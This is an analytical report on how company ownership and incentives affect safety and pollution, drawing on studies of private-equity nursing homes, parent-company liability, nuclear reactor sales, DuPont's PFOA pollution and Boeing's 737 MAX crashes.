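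### Private equity in nursing homes

A private-equity fund buys whole companies, mostly with borrowed money, and usually sells them within three to seven years. The fund's managers typically keep 20% of the gain, and the acquired company owes the debt. The managers therefore have strong reasons to raise profits quickly, and they lose relatively little if the company fails, like the indebted owner in Jensen and Meckling's model.

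*Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) examined 128 deals in which private equity funds bought 1,674 American nursing homes. It used the records of 4.2 million short-stay patients, most of them recovering from a hospital procedure, who were covered by Medicare, the federal health insurance for older people. About one in six of these patients died in the home or within 90 days of leaving it.

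After a buyout, the death rate rose by 0.3 percentage points compared with other homes, or about 2% of the average. But the homes also began to admit healthier patients, with less dementia and less need for help in daily life, which would hide a decline in care. Gupta and colleagues corrected for this by using the distance between patients and fund-owned homes. People tend to choose a home nearby, and this distance is almost unrelated to how ill they are. Patients who went to a fund-owned home because it was closer had a death rate about two percentage points higher, or 11% of the average. If that applies to everyone who stayed in these homes, the buyouts caused about 22,500 deaths over twelve years. The 0.3-point estimate would imply fewer than 5,000.

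The homes cut the hours of nursing assistants and other front-line nurses by about 3% per patient. They increased the hours of registered nurses, the most qualified group, by about 10%, perhaps because regulators watch that number closely. Deaths rose proportionally more among patients with few other illnesses (14%) than among the sickest (8%). Gupta and colleagues suggest that healthier patients depend more on someone helping them to the toilet or keeping them clean than on medical skill. But they calculate from earlier research that the cut in front-line staff would raise the death rate by only about a quarter of a percentage point, an eighth of the increase they found.

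The nursing homes did not report higher profits after a buyout, but they paid more in management fees, rent and interest. In one of the largest deals, the Carlyle Group bought the chain HCR ManorCare in 2007 for about $6.3 billion, three quarters of it borrowed. Four years later it sold the chain's buildings for $6.1 billion, and the homes then had to pay rent on them. The chain went bankrupt in 2018.

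The study's weak point is how the funds chose homes. Distance corrects for which patients go to a fund-owned home, but not for the funds' tendency to buy homes that were larger, more urban and lower-rated than average. Death rates at those homes showed no unusual trend before the sale, so the result is less likely to be a coincidence. The researchers also left out nonprofit homes, so the study compares stronger with weaker pressure for profit and can't show how homes without profit-seeking owners would do. Funds don't always make care worse. Gupta and colleagues cite work by Gandhi, Song and Upadrashta, who found that buyouts increased nurse staffing where homes faced many competitors and reduced it where they faced few.

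### Listed companies and private ones

In *Corporate governance and pollution externalities of public and private firms*, Shive and Forster (2019) used greenhouse gas data from 2007 to 2016 and found that independent private companies were less likely to pollute than listed ones. They were also less likely to incur penalties from the Environmental Protection Agency. Private companies owned by investment funds did no better than listed ones. Whether a company answers to outside investors who want a return may therefore matter more than whether its shares trade on an exchange.

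Shive and Forster allowed for industry, location and many other differences between companies, but they didn't observe the same company under two kinds of owner. A family's concern for its town may lead it both to refuse to sell the business and to pay for cleaner equipment, in which case private ownership isn't the cause of the lower emissions. Shive told Roddel, in *Independent, private firms pollute less than public firms, study shows*, that this was "a very tough question to answer in a general sample of firms".

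*Firm Ownership and Pollution* offers a theory that predicts the opposite result, because small shareholders should want cleaner companies than large ones do. Suppose a filter costs a company $500,000 and spares each of a town's 1,000 residents $600 of harm. A resident who owns a thousandth of the shares loses $500 and gains $600, so she wants the filter, while one who owns a tenth loses $50,000 for the same $600 and opposes it. A listed company with thousands of small owners should then be cleaner than a family firm. But the theory applies only if small shareholders live with the pollution and cast the votes themselves, and most holders of American public stock do neither.

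Coal mining allows a closer comparison, because mines produce much the same thing and keep detailed safety records. Gilje and Wittry, in *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, found that American mines became much less safe under listed owners, mainly where productivity rose most. They point to two likely causes: shareholders of listed companies know less than the managers do, as in Stein's model, and private owners often have ties to the miners' communities. A listed company may also prefer to buy mines it can work harder, which would make the effect of listing look larger than it is.

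Large shareholders can make up for some of this if they watch the company. Shive and Forster found lower emissions at listed companies where mutual funds held more of the shares. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Corporate Governance Shapes Social Costs* (2025) points out that when big institutions such as Norway's sovereign wealth fund sold their coal shares on political grounds, the mining companies lost some of their most active owners. Investors who sell to avoid complicity may therefore leave miners with less protection.

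### Parents that stop paying for their subsidiaries

Limited liability protects parent companies as well as individual shareholders. A chemical group can put a dirty plant into a subsidiary, and if the cleanup costs more than the subsidiary owns, the parent normally pays none of the rest. The judgment-proof model predicts that such plants will pollute too much.

A Supreme Court decision made it possible to test this. The American "Superfund" law of 1980 lets the EPA charge a toxic site's owners or operators for its cleanup, but federal courts disagreed about when a parent company counted as an operator. Courts in some regions held a parent liable if it had the power to control its subsidiary or was closely involved in running it. Courts in other regions held it liable only if it had abused the corporate form, for instance to commit fraud. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme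 Court rejected the broad tests and ruled that a parent was liable as an operator only if it had run the polluting facility itself. The ruling gave parents in the first group of regions much more protection and changed little in the others.

*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) compares plants in the two groups of regions from 1994 to 2003, including plants with the same parent. It estimates that plants whose parents gained protection put 5% to 9% more toxic waste into the ground over the next five years. At plants with listed parents, the increase was about 17%. The amount didn't change at plants without a parent company, so a regional boom or a shift in local attitudes probably wasn't the cause. Plants with newly protected parents didn't produce more goods, but they made about 16% fewer waste-reducing changes to equipment and processes.

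The pattern fits the judgment-proof model closely. The increase came from subsidiaries that were slow to pay their bills, as the model predicts, because a parent's protection matters only when the subsidiary can't pay. It also came from parents whose executives held stock options or other pay that gains value when the share price is more volatile. Executives of private companies receive less of this kind of pay, which may be why listed parents reacted more strongly. Investors seem to have recognized the value of the protection, since parents with many plants in the affected regions gained roughly 1% in market value after the court heard the arguments. Their share prices didn't react to the ruling itself, perhaps because investors already expected it.

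The estimate for waste, however, depends heavily on the statistical method. Plants reported no ground waste in nearly 85% of the records, and Akey and Appel analysed the logarithm of the pounds released plus one. On that scale, an increase from zero to 100 pounds counts as much as one from 1,000 to about 101,000. Poisson regression, a common alternative for data with many zeros, estimates the proportional change in the average number of pounds. On the same data it gives a fall of about 5%, with a margin of error from a 27% fall to a 25% rise. The ruling may therefore have led many plants to pollute slightly more without increasing the total. The drop in equipment changes is stronger evidence that parents became less careful, because it doesn't depend on the logarithm.

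### Reactors and factories that became safer

In the years around 2000, American utilities sold about half the country's commercial nuclear reactors to independent power producers. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would ignore safety to make money. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared these reactors with those that utilities kept and found that safety improved after the sales and that the sold reactors generated more electricity.

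The likely reason is that the new owners earned their money differently. Regulators had set the utilities' prices. *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson, 2019) explains that a company under this system earns a return on the capital it has prudently invested, however well or badly it runs its plant. An independent producer earns money only when it has power to sell. If it sells the output of a 1,000-megawatt reactor at $40 per megawatt-hour, it loses almost $1 million in revenue each day the reactor is idle. Many faults that endanger a reactor also force it to shut down, so the owner has a financial reason to prevent them. Operating efficiency rose by about 10% after the sales, mostly because the reactors shut down less often and for less time.

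Most of the utilities in Hausman's study had shareholders too, so the result doesn't show that profit-seeking owners are safer than other owners. The sales also coincided with the end of price regulation, and the improvement may come from the new prices, the new owners or both. The safety records cover only lesser events, since none of these reactors melted down. An owner could get better at preventing the faults that stop a reactor while neglecting a rarer danger that gives no warning. The operator might also be judgment-proof after a meltdown, like the utility in Shavell's example.

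Private equity did very badly in nursing homes, but its buyouts of listed American companies reduced injuries among employees. Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, found a large and lasting fall in injury rates after these buyouts. Terry College of Business' *Study finds private equity buyouts create safer workplaces* puts the fall at 11% to 15%. The companies also committed fewer safety violations.

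In a 2018 draft, Cohn and colleagues reported no such fall in injuries when funds bought companies that were already private. A fund brings debt and its own managers to both kinds of company, but only a listed one leaves the stock market, so the comparison helps separate the effect of leaving it. The fall at listed companies was also linked to relief from pressure for short-term results, which agrees with Caskey and Ozel's finding that injuries are higher at companies that only just reach an earnings forecast. The fall is more surprising given Cohn and Wardlaw's finding that debt goes with more injuries, since buyouts add a lot of debt. Something else about these buyouts outweighed any harm from the borrowing.

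The job cuts came mostly at workplaces with few injuries, so the companies probably didn't look safer just because funds closed their most dangerous workplaces. The funds also had a financial reason to reduce injuries. McCombs School of Business' *Workplace Injuries Decline After Private Equity Buyouts* mentions that work may stop while someone investigates an injury, and that fewer injuries could mean fewer lawsuits. Companies whose injury rates fell further were more likely to return to the stock market, which is one way for a fund to sell its stake. But good management could explain both the lower injury rates and the return to the market, and funds may have chosen companies whose safety they already expected to improve.

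### Foundations and public benefit corporations

All these studies compare companies that seek a profit for somebody. Companies controlled by charitable foundations would better test what happens when that motive is weaker. Denmark has several large ones, including the drug maker Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg, and the OpenAI Foundation's control of OpenAI is a recent American variant. A foundation has no shareholders, so a bidder can't buy it out, which blocks the takeovers that cause amoral drift in Hart and Zingales's model. Its trustees also don't personally gain when the company saves money by skipping an inspection.

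The models don't imply that such a company will be safe. Novo Nordisk and Carlsberg also have outside shareholders and listed shares, so their managers still face analysts' forecasts. The increase in pollution at Chinese state-owned companies under earnings pressure suggests that a controlling owner with public aims may not be enough.

None of the studies above includes foundation-controlled companies or public benefit corporations as a separate group, so they provide no direct evidence that either form makes a company safer. Figures on such companies' profits or survival wouldn't provide it either, because a company can last for a century while its waste harms people nearby. A useful study would compare injuries or emissions at the same sites before and after a change of form. Otherwise it might only measure differences between founders, since people who choose to set up a public benefit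 corporation probably care more about the public to begin with. Delaware has allowed public benefit corporations only since 2013, so there has been little time to detect a difference in rare accidents.

### Why similar owners had opposite effects

Private-equity funds made nursing homes deadlier and other workplaces safer, so the type of owner can't determine the outcome by itself. The cases studied differ in who is harmed, whether those people can foresee the harm, and whether an accident interrupts the owner's income.

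| Change | Who suffers | Can they see the danger? | Does an accident stop revenue? | Safety afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funds buy nursing homes | Frail patients | Rarely | No, a new patient takes the bed | Worse |
| Parents gain protection from cleanup costs | Neighbours, often years later | Rarely | Seldom | Probably worse |
| Coal mines have listed owners | Miners | Partly | Yes, but so do many precautions | Worse |
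| Producers buy reactors | Neighbours | Rarely | Yes | Better |
| Funds buy listed companies | Employees | Often | Often, for a time | Better |

Reactor safety improved even though people living nearby are outsiders who can't judge a reactor's condition, probably because a faulty reactor earns nothing. Safety got worse in mines, where workers are beside the danger every day. A mine often has to stop digging to stay safe, so the precaution reduces the owner's output. The important difference is therefore whether a precaution keeps the business running or interrupts it, and many companies will have precautions of both kinds.

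When an accident doesn't stop revenue, an owner may still lose customers who notice the harm, but nursing homes mostly didn't. Gupta and colleagues cite research that found little or no change in demand when homes published poor quality ratings. The average home also gets three quarters of its revenue from the government. After buyouts, inspectors' ratings fell only at homes that depended heavily on Medicare. Gupta and colleagues expect that funds would behave quite differently if the government paid for good results instead of for each day a patient stays.

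Five cases are too few to prove these conditions, especially since the conditions were drawn from the same results they are meant to explain. But the conditions are consistent with models of deterrence and reputation that economists had developed earlier for other reasons. The models and the cases both suggest that the least safe product is one that harms people slowly and out of sight while it continues to sell. Chen and Wittry (2026) give the example of opioids, which a drug company may market aggressively because addiction and overdoses cost society far more than the company will have to pay.

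## DuPont and the chemical PFOA

For decades, DuPont made Teflon with PFOA, a chemical that slowly and invisibly harmed people living nearby. Lawsuits later forced DuPont to hand over thousands of internal documents, so outsiders can compare what its managers knew with what they decided. Shapira and Zingales used these documents to assess whether polluting was profitable for DuPont, in a 2017 working paper and a revised version for the *Harvard Environmental Law Review* in 2026.

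### What the company knew

PFOA, which DuPont called C8, smooths the chemical reaction that produces Teflon. DuPont bought it from its manufacturer, 3M, and began using it in 1951 at the Washington Works plant on the Ohio River in West Virginia. By 2003 the plant had released more than 1.7 million pounds of it into the river, through its smokestacks, and into landfills that leached it into drinking wells.

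DuPont's chief toxicologist found by the early 1960s that PFOA enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits, and in 1979 the company's laboratory reported that it killed dogs. By then DuPont also knew that PFOA doesn't break down in nature and builds up in the body. In 1981, 3M reported eye defects in the foetuses of exposed rats. DuPont moved women out of the PFOA unit and monitored seven babies of exposed employees. Two of the babies had defects of the eyes and nostrils, but DuPont didn't tell the authorities or the plant's neighbours.

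A DuPont memo of February 1982, McKusick's *Meeting with 3M on C-8 (FC-143)*, describes two 3M studies of birth defects, one in rats and one in rabbits, that found no effect. Shapira and Zingales don't mention these studies. In 1984 DuPont employees quietly collected tap water from homes and public fountains near the plant, and some of the samples contained PFOA.

### The 1984 meeting

Executives met at DuPont's headquarters on May 22, 1984, to discuss the results. According to Shapira and Zingales, the executives could stop using PFOA, keep using it and incinerate the waste, or keep using it without an incinerator. They expected the legal and medical departments to favour stopping. DuPont kept using PFOA without the incinerator and more than doubled production.

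Schmid's *C-8 Meeting Summary*, one participant's record of the meeting, reports a consensus that PFOA "does not pose a health hazard at low level chronic exposure". But according to a passage reproduced by EWG, an environmental campaign group, the executives also agreed that the deciding issue was "corporate image, and corporate liability". They considered only the extra liability the company would incur from then on, because it was "already liable for the past 32 years".

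The executives may have believed that low doses were safe, and Shapira and Zingales concede that the documents contain no clear evidence of a conscious decision to hurt anyone. They reply that the summary omitted key findings and discussed safe exposure levels only for employees, not for the community. In 1991, when DuPont's scientists asked for money to study the effects of exposure, executives decided to "do the study after we are sued". They would have had less reason to put off the study if they had been confident that PFOA was harmless.

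The decision at the meeting was also less final than it sounds. Schmid noted that the department still had to develop a position on eliminating exposure outside the plant, and Zipfel's *C-8 Reduction & Control Programs* (1987) shows that DuPont had a plan to reduce and control PFOA three years later. The company seems to have declined the incinerator repeatedly. At a 2017 trial, it argued that burning PFOA might have released another toxic chemical. Shapira and Zingales reply in their working paper that company documents gave cost as a reason for the refusal and included designs to prevent such a release.

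### Whether the incinerator would have paid

The executives had an estimate that the incinerator would cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run. Shapira and Zingales discount the running costs at 5.6% a year after inflation, which gives a total of $18.8 million in 1984 dollars.

They estimate the damage to health at $369 million in 1984 dollars, compared with about $350 million in the 2017 version. The estimate covers 70,000 people in the six nearest water districts from 1984 to 2013, and six diseases that an independent scientific panel later linked to PFOA, including kidney and testicular cancer. They value each expected death at $3.6 million. The estimate excludes environmental damage and harm to people who lived elsewhere.

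Shapira and Zingales call this very conservative, but one assumption isn't. They assume that all 70,000 people faced the doubled risk of kidney cancer that the panel associated with the highest exposure. Kidney cancer accounts for almost four fifths of the 2017 total. Even without it, the 2017 figures leave about $75 million of harm, four times the cost of the incinerator, so society would clearly have gained from building the incinerator.

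DuPont's shareholders would have gained from the incinerator only if it saved the company enough in legal costs. Shapira and Zingales assume that executives foresaw exactly what DuPont would pay if caught. They discount each payment at 9.8%, the interest rate on short-term government debt in 1984.

| Payment | Amount | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement over drinking water, 2005 | $107 million | $15 million |
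| Health study and medical monitoring, 2005 | $350 million | $49 million |
| Settlement with the EPA for withholding information, 2005 | $16.5 million | $2 million |
| Settlement of about 3,500 injury claims, 2017 | $670.7 million | $31 million |
| Total | $1,144 million | $97 million |

If being caught would cost DuPont a total of $100 million, after rounding, the $18.8 million incinerator paid for itself only if the chance of being caught was above 19% ($18.8 million divided by $100 million). Giving up PFOA would have put profits of $100 million to $200 million a year at risk, worth about $1.1 billion in 1984, so it wouldn't have been worthwhile for shareholders even if punishment was certain.

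The 2017 settlement was by far the largest payment, but a 33-year delay reduced its value to about a twelfth of the estimated harm. Shapira and Zingales understate the effect of the delay when they equate $1 billion paid in 2017 with $100 million in 1984. Discounted at 9.8% a year, the 2017 payment would have been worth $46 million in 1984. Their total is higher because DuPont owed two fifths of the money 12 years earlier.

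Other assumptions shift the 19% in both directions:

| Changed assumption | Chance of being caught above which the incinerator pays |
|---|---|
| None | 19% |
| The incinerator runs for 28 years instead of forever | 15% |
| The discount rate is 13.5%, the 1984 rate on ten-year government debt | 27% |
| The incinerator prevents only half of the legal bill | 38% |

The health estimate covers 28 years, so the incinerator's running costs should too. But a long-term interest rate suits payments decades away better than a short-term one. An incinerator also couldn't have removed the PFOA already in the ground and water, or DuPont's liability for it, so it would probably have saved the company much less than the full $100 million. On balance, these corrections strengthen the case that polluting was profitable, although the calculation leaves out any loss of reputation, which would weaken that case.

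### Payments since 2017

DuPont separated its PFOA business into a new company, Chemours, in 2015, and the two now share the costs with Corteva, DuPont's former agriculture division. The three companies have since agreed to pay much larger sums over PFAS, the family of long-lasting "forever chemicals" that includes PFOA. They settled about 95 more Ohio cases for $83 million, according to Claims Journal's *DuPont, Chemours Reach Agreement Over 'Forever Chemicals'* (2021). Dhumal and Saha (2025) report settlements of $1.19 billion with water providers and $110 million with the state of Ohio in 2023, and $875 million with New Jersey in 2025, to be paid over 25 years.

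In June 2026 Chemours agreed to a federal settlement worth about $450 million. It includes $60 million for pollution controls in West Virginia, according to the Justice Department. In September Chemours, DuPont and Corteva settled with North Carolina and local bodies there for $455 million (Claims Journal, *Chemours, DuPont, Corteva Settle North Carolina 'Forever Chemicals' Claims for $455M*, 2026).

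These settlements come to more than $3 billion, but discounted to 1984 at 9.8% a year, they add only about $60 million to the total. Including them lowers the minimum chance of being caught that would have justified the incinerator from 19% to about 12%. Even that drop overstates their importance, because much of the money is for pollution from other plants and other chemicals, which an incinerator at Washington Works wouldn't have prevented.

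### The chance of being caught

Shapira and Zingales argue that executives in 1984 could reasonably have put the chance of being caught below 19%, because it took four unlikely events to make DuPont pay:

- The Tennants, farmers whose cattle died after drinking from a creek near a DuPont landfill, found Robert Bilott through a family connection. He was a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies, and he knew how to search their files.
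- DuPont's own lawyers wrote frank emails before they understood that a court could make the company hand them over.
- West Virginia's highest court had just allowed people exposed to a hazardous substance to claim the cost of medical monitoring without proving that they were ill.
- Bilott's team spent $70 million of settlement money on research instead of sending residents small cheques. It offered each resident $400 for a blood test and an interview, and about 65,000 took part.

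If these events were independent and each had an even chance, all four would happen only 6.25% of the time.

This reasoning is flawed because almost any outcome looks improbable once someone lists the steps that led to it, and DuPont might have been caught in some other way. If there were three more independent ways to be caught, each as unlikely as the first, the total chance of detection would be about 23%, high enough to justify the incinerator.

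Better evidence comes from 1991, when the EPA offered chemical companies reduced penalties for reporting risks late. It received 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous 15 years combined. Companies had evidently withheld many reports of risks, though these numbers don't show how often victims eventually found out.

None of the documents gives the executives' own estimate of the chance, and it is unclear how large a bill they expected in 1984. Shapira and Zingales rely on a description of PFOA as DuPont's "number one legal issue", but date it to the 1980s in one place and the early 1990s in another. The working paper cites a 1992 letter warning that PFOA could become the company's "biggest tort issue". The executives may have become much more worried after the meeting.

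### How lawsuits, regulation and reputation failed together

A company that escapes liability in court might still face penalties from regulators or damage to its reputation. Shapira and Zingales argue that all three deterrents failed because DuPont controlled the information they depended on.

Victims couldn't sue over a chemical they had never heard of. DuPont also limited the written evidence. One of its lawyers held workshops on what not to write down about PFOA, and executives who received a 1994 memo had to return their numbered copies for shredding. When victims do sue, chemical companies often pay them to stay silent as part of the settlement. DuPont sought gag orders against Bilott, but he still sent his evidence to the authorities. The West Virginia Department of Environmental Protection's *Public Meeting Regarding C8* (2002) lists a legal letter of March 2001 among the reasons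 for the department's investigation.

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 treated chemicals already in use as safe unless the EPA had evidence of a substantial risk, and in practice only the manufacturers could supply that evidence. DuPont reported PFOA under several names. Its own guideline for the community was one part per billion, but a team it formed with the state regulator raised the acceptable level to 150. The team's leader destroyed her notes, and files recovered from her computer showed that she had originally favoured a limit of one part per billion. The state official who signed the first agreement with DuPont later joined the consulting firm that DuPont paid to carry it out.

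Reputation failed to deter DuPont partly because the scandal came so late. By the time the national press took notice in 2003, 19 of the company's 29 directors from 1984 had died or retired. Shapira and Zingales found no coverage that blamed any of the directors. The local press depended on DuPont's advertising, and neighbours shunned the Tennants for challenging the area's biggest employer. Consumers had little reason to stop buying Teflon, since the pollution didn't make their pans worse.

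DuPont behaved differently when it had the public's attention. Shapira and Zingales point out in the 2017 version of their paper that in 1988 the company voluntarily gave up making the aerosol chemicals suspected of destroying the ozone layer, and its chief executive won international praise for the decision. Almost nobody outside the industry knew that PFOA existed, so cleaning it up would have earned no such praise.

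Each failure also made the others worse. DuPont cited the regulators' inaction as evidence that PFOA was safe, which helped it in court and in the press. Once Bilott had obtained the documents, this effect reversed. Reporters had something reliable to quote, their coverage pushed the EPA to act, and the EPA's action led to more coverage and more lawsuits.

### Shareholders' interests or managers' own

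The 2017 paper claims to rule out bad governance as the cause, because shareholders could expect to gain from polluting. The 2026 version says only that polluting "may very well have been" the choice that maximized shareholder value. The weaker claim is right, since a decision can benefit shareholders without being made for their sake. DuPont's senior executives had bonuses tied to earnings, and most would have left before any large bill came due, so they had reason to refuse the incinerator even if shareholders stood to lose. The documents also contain no sign that the chief executive or the board took an active part.

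The sums were small for both shareholders and managers. At a 10% chance of being caught, refusing the incinerator saved shareholders about $9 million on average. Running it would have cost at most 1% of the yearly profit that depended on PFOA. The working paper suggests another possible motive for refusing it. A visible clean-up might have alerted the public to the previous 32 years of pollution, which could have threatened the whole business, so secrecy may have mattered more than the price of the equipment. Shareholders and managers would both have benefited from the secrecy, and their interests can't be separated in this case.

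Shapira and Zingales doubt that a shareholder vote would have helped, partly because one large shareholder had too much to lose. This reason is plausible for a vote to stop using PFOA, but not for a vote on the incinerator, which cost about 5% of the estimated harm. A shareholder who gave her neighbours' losses even a tenth of the weight of her own would have approved the incinerator, and the investors in Bonnefon and colleagues' auctions gave a charity's losses about six tenths. Shapira and Zingales make a stronger objection when they argue that DuPont would hardly have told shareholders what they were voting on.

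Shapira and Zingales chose DuPont because its good reputation made it an unlikely offender, so if deterrents failed there, they may fail elsewhere too. But the company's files are public only because people fell ill and sued. No comparable archive exists for companies that prevented such pollution, for example by installing an incinerator. The case therefore shows that legal liability, regulation and reputation can all fail at once, but not how often they do.

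### Proposed remedies

Heavier penalties give companies more reason to hide what they know, so Shapira and Zingales would rather make secrets harder to keep. They want employees who expose pollution to receive a share of the penalty, as people who expose fraud against the government already do. A 3M employee's report to the regulator led the company to announce in 2000 that it would stop making PFOA, but nobody at DuPont made such a report. One DuPont insider said he kept quiet because his pay supported his family.

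They would also tax settlements that contain secrecy clauses. Courts would order companies to pay for research, and would assume the worst about any evidence the companies destroyed. Stricter oversight duties would make it harder for directors to stay ignorant, although a 2025 change to Delaware law has limited shareholders' access to the documents they need to enforce those duties. Manufacturers of chemicals that don't break down would have to prove safety first. The 2017 version also suggested that a senior executive should personally sign the company's reports to the regulator.

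Courts would add compound interest to damages, at the rate the company pays to borrow, to make delay less profitable. If DuPont had paid everything ten years earlier, the bill would have been worth about $255 million in 1984, and a 7.4% chance of being caught would have been enough to justify the incinerator. Interest that fully offset the delay would have lowered that threshold to less than 2%. But DuPont paid nearly all of the money in settlements, where no judge adds interest, so the reform would work only if victims could use the prospect of interest at trial to demand more in negotiations.

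## Boeing and the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, less than two years after the model began carrying passengers. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa on March 10, 2019, killing 157. Investigators found the main cause quickly and shareholders lost billions, whereas DuPont's pollution went untraced for decades.

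The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) traces the decisions behind the crashes. It draws on about 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, airlines, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, the American regulator) and others. Democratic staff wrote the report, and Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* reports that the committee's Republicans called it "partisan". The internal emails and interviews quoted in the House report are therefore better evidence than its conclusions.

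### The answer to Airbus

In December 2010 Boeing's main rival, Airbus, launched the A320neo, an existing airliner with new engines that promised up to 15% better fuel efficiency. A month later the head of Boeing's airliner division told employees that he didn't expect to put new engines on the 737, and that a new small plane was probably the right answer. In spring 2011 American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing planes for more than a decade, warned Boeing's chief executive that it was about to order hundreds from Airbus. By August Boeing had launched a 737 with new engines and had commitments for 496 of them. One industry analyst estimated that updating the 737 would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for an entirely new plane.

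The 737 sits low to the ground, so Boeing had to mount the MAX's larger engines further forward and higher on the wings, which made the plane less stable in some conditions. To correct this, engineers added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high relative to the oncoming air. The plane had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on only one. If that sensor failed, MCAS could repeatedly push the nose down when nothing was wrong.

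The committee summarizes the Indonesian investigators' final report and the Ethiopian investigators' interim report, which both describe this failure. MCAS activated more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight and four times on the Ethiopian one. The Lion Air plane had developed the same fault a day earlier, and a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told the crew which switches would stop it. The captain didn't record that they had used the switches, so the next crew didn't know about it.

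### Keeping pilots out of the simulator

Boeing wanted pilots of the older 737 to move to the MAX without training in a flight simulator, which would have taken time and cost airlines money. The chief project engineer, Michael Teal, told the committee's staff that this was a "design objective". In December 2011 Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on every MAX if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest later had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the promise could have cost Boeing between $200 million and $391 million.

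MCAS threatened this objective. In June 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe it as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function might have "a greater certification and training impact". In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and had called the outcome "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing repeated the finding in at least six internal documents. The rules didn't require it to tell the FAA, airlines or pilots, and the committee found no evidence that it did.

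On March 30, 2016, Teal and the head of the MAX programme approved a redesign that made MCAS more powerful at low speed. Within hours, Boeing obtained the FAA's permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed didn't know about the redesign, though the committee couldn't establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request. Boeing's engineers never repeated their failure analysis for the redesigned system. Teal later said that when he approved the redesign, he didn't know that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly or that the test pilot had needed ten seconds to respond to it.

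In August 2016 the FAA provisionally agreed that pilots could switch to the MAX without simulator training, and it estimated that their computer course would take about two hours.

Boeing also kept quiet about a fault in an alert that should have warned pilots when the two sensors disagreed. It learned in August 2017 that the alert didn't work on more than 80% of MAXs, and planned to fix it in 2020. It didn't tell the FAA or its customers until after the Lion Air crash, by which time it had delivered about 200 planes with the fault.

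### Which financial pressures mattered

The sales terms are the best evidence that money was a cause, because Boeing stood to lose a specific sum if the FAA required simulator training. The 2013 minutes record training as a reason for playing down MCAS. That year managers rejected an engineer's proposal for a second, computed measure of airspeed, partly because of its cost and partly because it might have led to simulator training. In 2017 the chief technical pilot, who had been talking airlines out of simulator training, wrote to a colleague, "I save this company a sick amount of $$$$." The goal of avoiding simulator training explains why pilots knew so little about MCAS, but it doesn't explain why engineers let the system depend on one sensor.

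The evidence on deadlines is weaker. Managers had a countdown clock in their conference room, and the head of the programme called it an "excitement generator". The clock shows that the programme was in a hurry, but not that a deadline led anyone to accept a single sensor or skip the new analysis. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a supervisor at the MAX factory, warned that pressure to build planes faster was causing defects. By his account, when he said the military would stop production over such problems, the general manager replied that the military "is not a profit-making organization". But Pierson was warning about assembly, and the flaw in MCAS was in its design, so his warning is better evidence of the background to the crashes than of their cause.

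Boeing also had cost targets to meet. In 2012 it cut 2,000 hours from the tests that check whether changes to a plane's electronics have broken something that used to work. Even at $500 an hour, the cut would have saved only $1 million, and it isn't clear that the extra testing would have exposed the flaw in MCAS.

Between 2013 and 2019 Boeing spent $43.1 billion buying back its own shares, more than four times the estimated cost of developing an entirely new plane. The economist William Lazonick argues that this may have left too little for design and testing. Boeing could have afforded more precautions, unlike the companies in Cohn and Wardlaw's study that neglected safety because they were short of cash. But the buybacks don't show that it gave up any particular precaution to pay for them.

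There is little evidence about how executives' pay affected safety on the MAX. Boeing gave Teal restricted stock after the plane's first flight, to thank him for keeping to the schedule. Holmstrom and Milgrom would expect such a reward to draw attention away from safety, which is harder to measure. But Teal said he didn't know the crucial facts about MCAS, and nothing shows that the award affected what he asked or approved.

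### Shareholders sue the directors

Investors didn't see the danger in time either. Boeing's shares rose from $383 shortly before the first crash to $440 shortly before the second, then fell to $355 by December 2019. A New York State pension fund, one of the shareholders that sued Boeing's directors, held about 1.2 million shares in 2020. A holding of that size lost about $100 million in value between the eve of the second crash and December 2019.

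Shareholders sued Boeing's directors on the company's behalf. Under Delaware law, the shareholders first had to show that a majority of the directors might be liable, and so couldn't fairly decide whether Boeing should sue. *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021) allowed the claim that the directors had breached their duty of oversight to proceed.

The first ground was that the board had no system for overseeing safety. According to the complaint, none of its committees was responsible for safety, and a former director had said that the board "doesn't have any tools to oversee" it. The boards of several airlines did have safety committees. Boeing had given the shareholders more than 630,000 pages of records, and Zurn inferred that any evidence in the directors' favour would have been in them. The second ground was that the directors had ignored warnings, including those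 that followed the Lion Air crash. At this stage a court accepts a complaint's allegations as true, and the parties settled before the allegations could be tested at trial.

The settlement brought Boeing $237.5 million, about 1% of what the crashes had cost it by 2020. That was still one of the largest settlements ever in a suit of this kind, according to *Duty of Oversight* (2026). Boeing also agreed to create a board committee for aerospace safety, to have at least three directors with relevant expertise, and to stop combining the jobs of chairman and chief executive.

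Zurn recognised the dead and their families as the primary victims, but the lawsuit was about harm to Boeing and its shareholders. If the decisions about MCAS had made Boeing richer, shareholders would have had no loss to recover, even if just as many passengers had died. Suits like this one can therefore punish directors for mistakes that hurt their own company, but they do little about harm to other people that the company profits from.

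### The door plug and later proceedings

In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that covers an unused door opening, blew off a 737 MAX 9 at 15,000 feet. The plane landed safely and eight people had minor injuries, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2026). Compliance Podcast Network's *Boeing, Caremark, and the Evidence of Good-Faith Oversight* reports that the plug had left Boeing's factory without four bolts meant to hold it in place. This time the fault was in assembly, the kind of problem Pierson had warned about.

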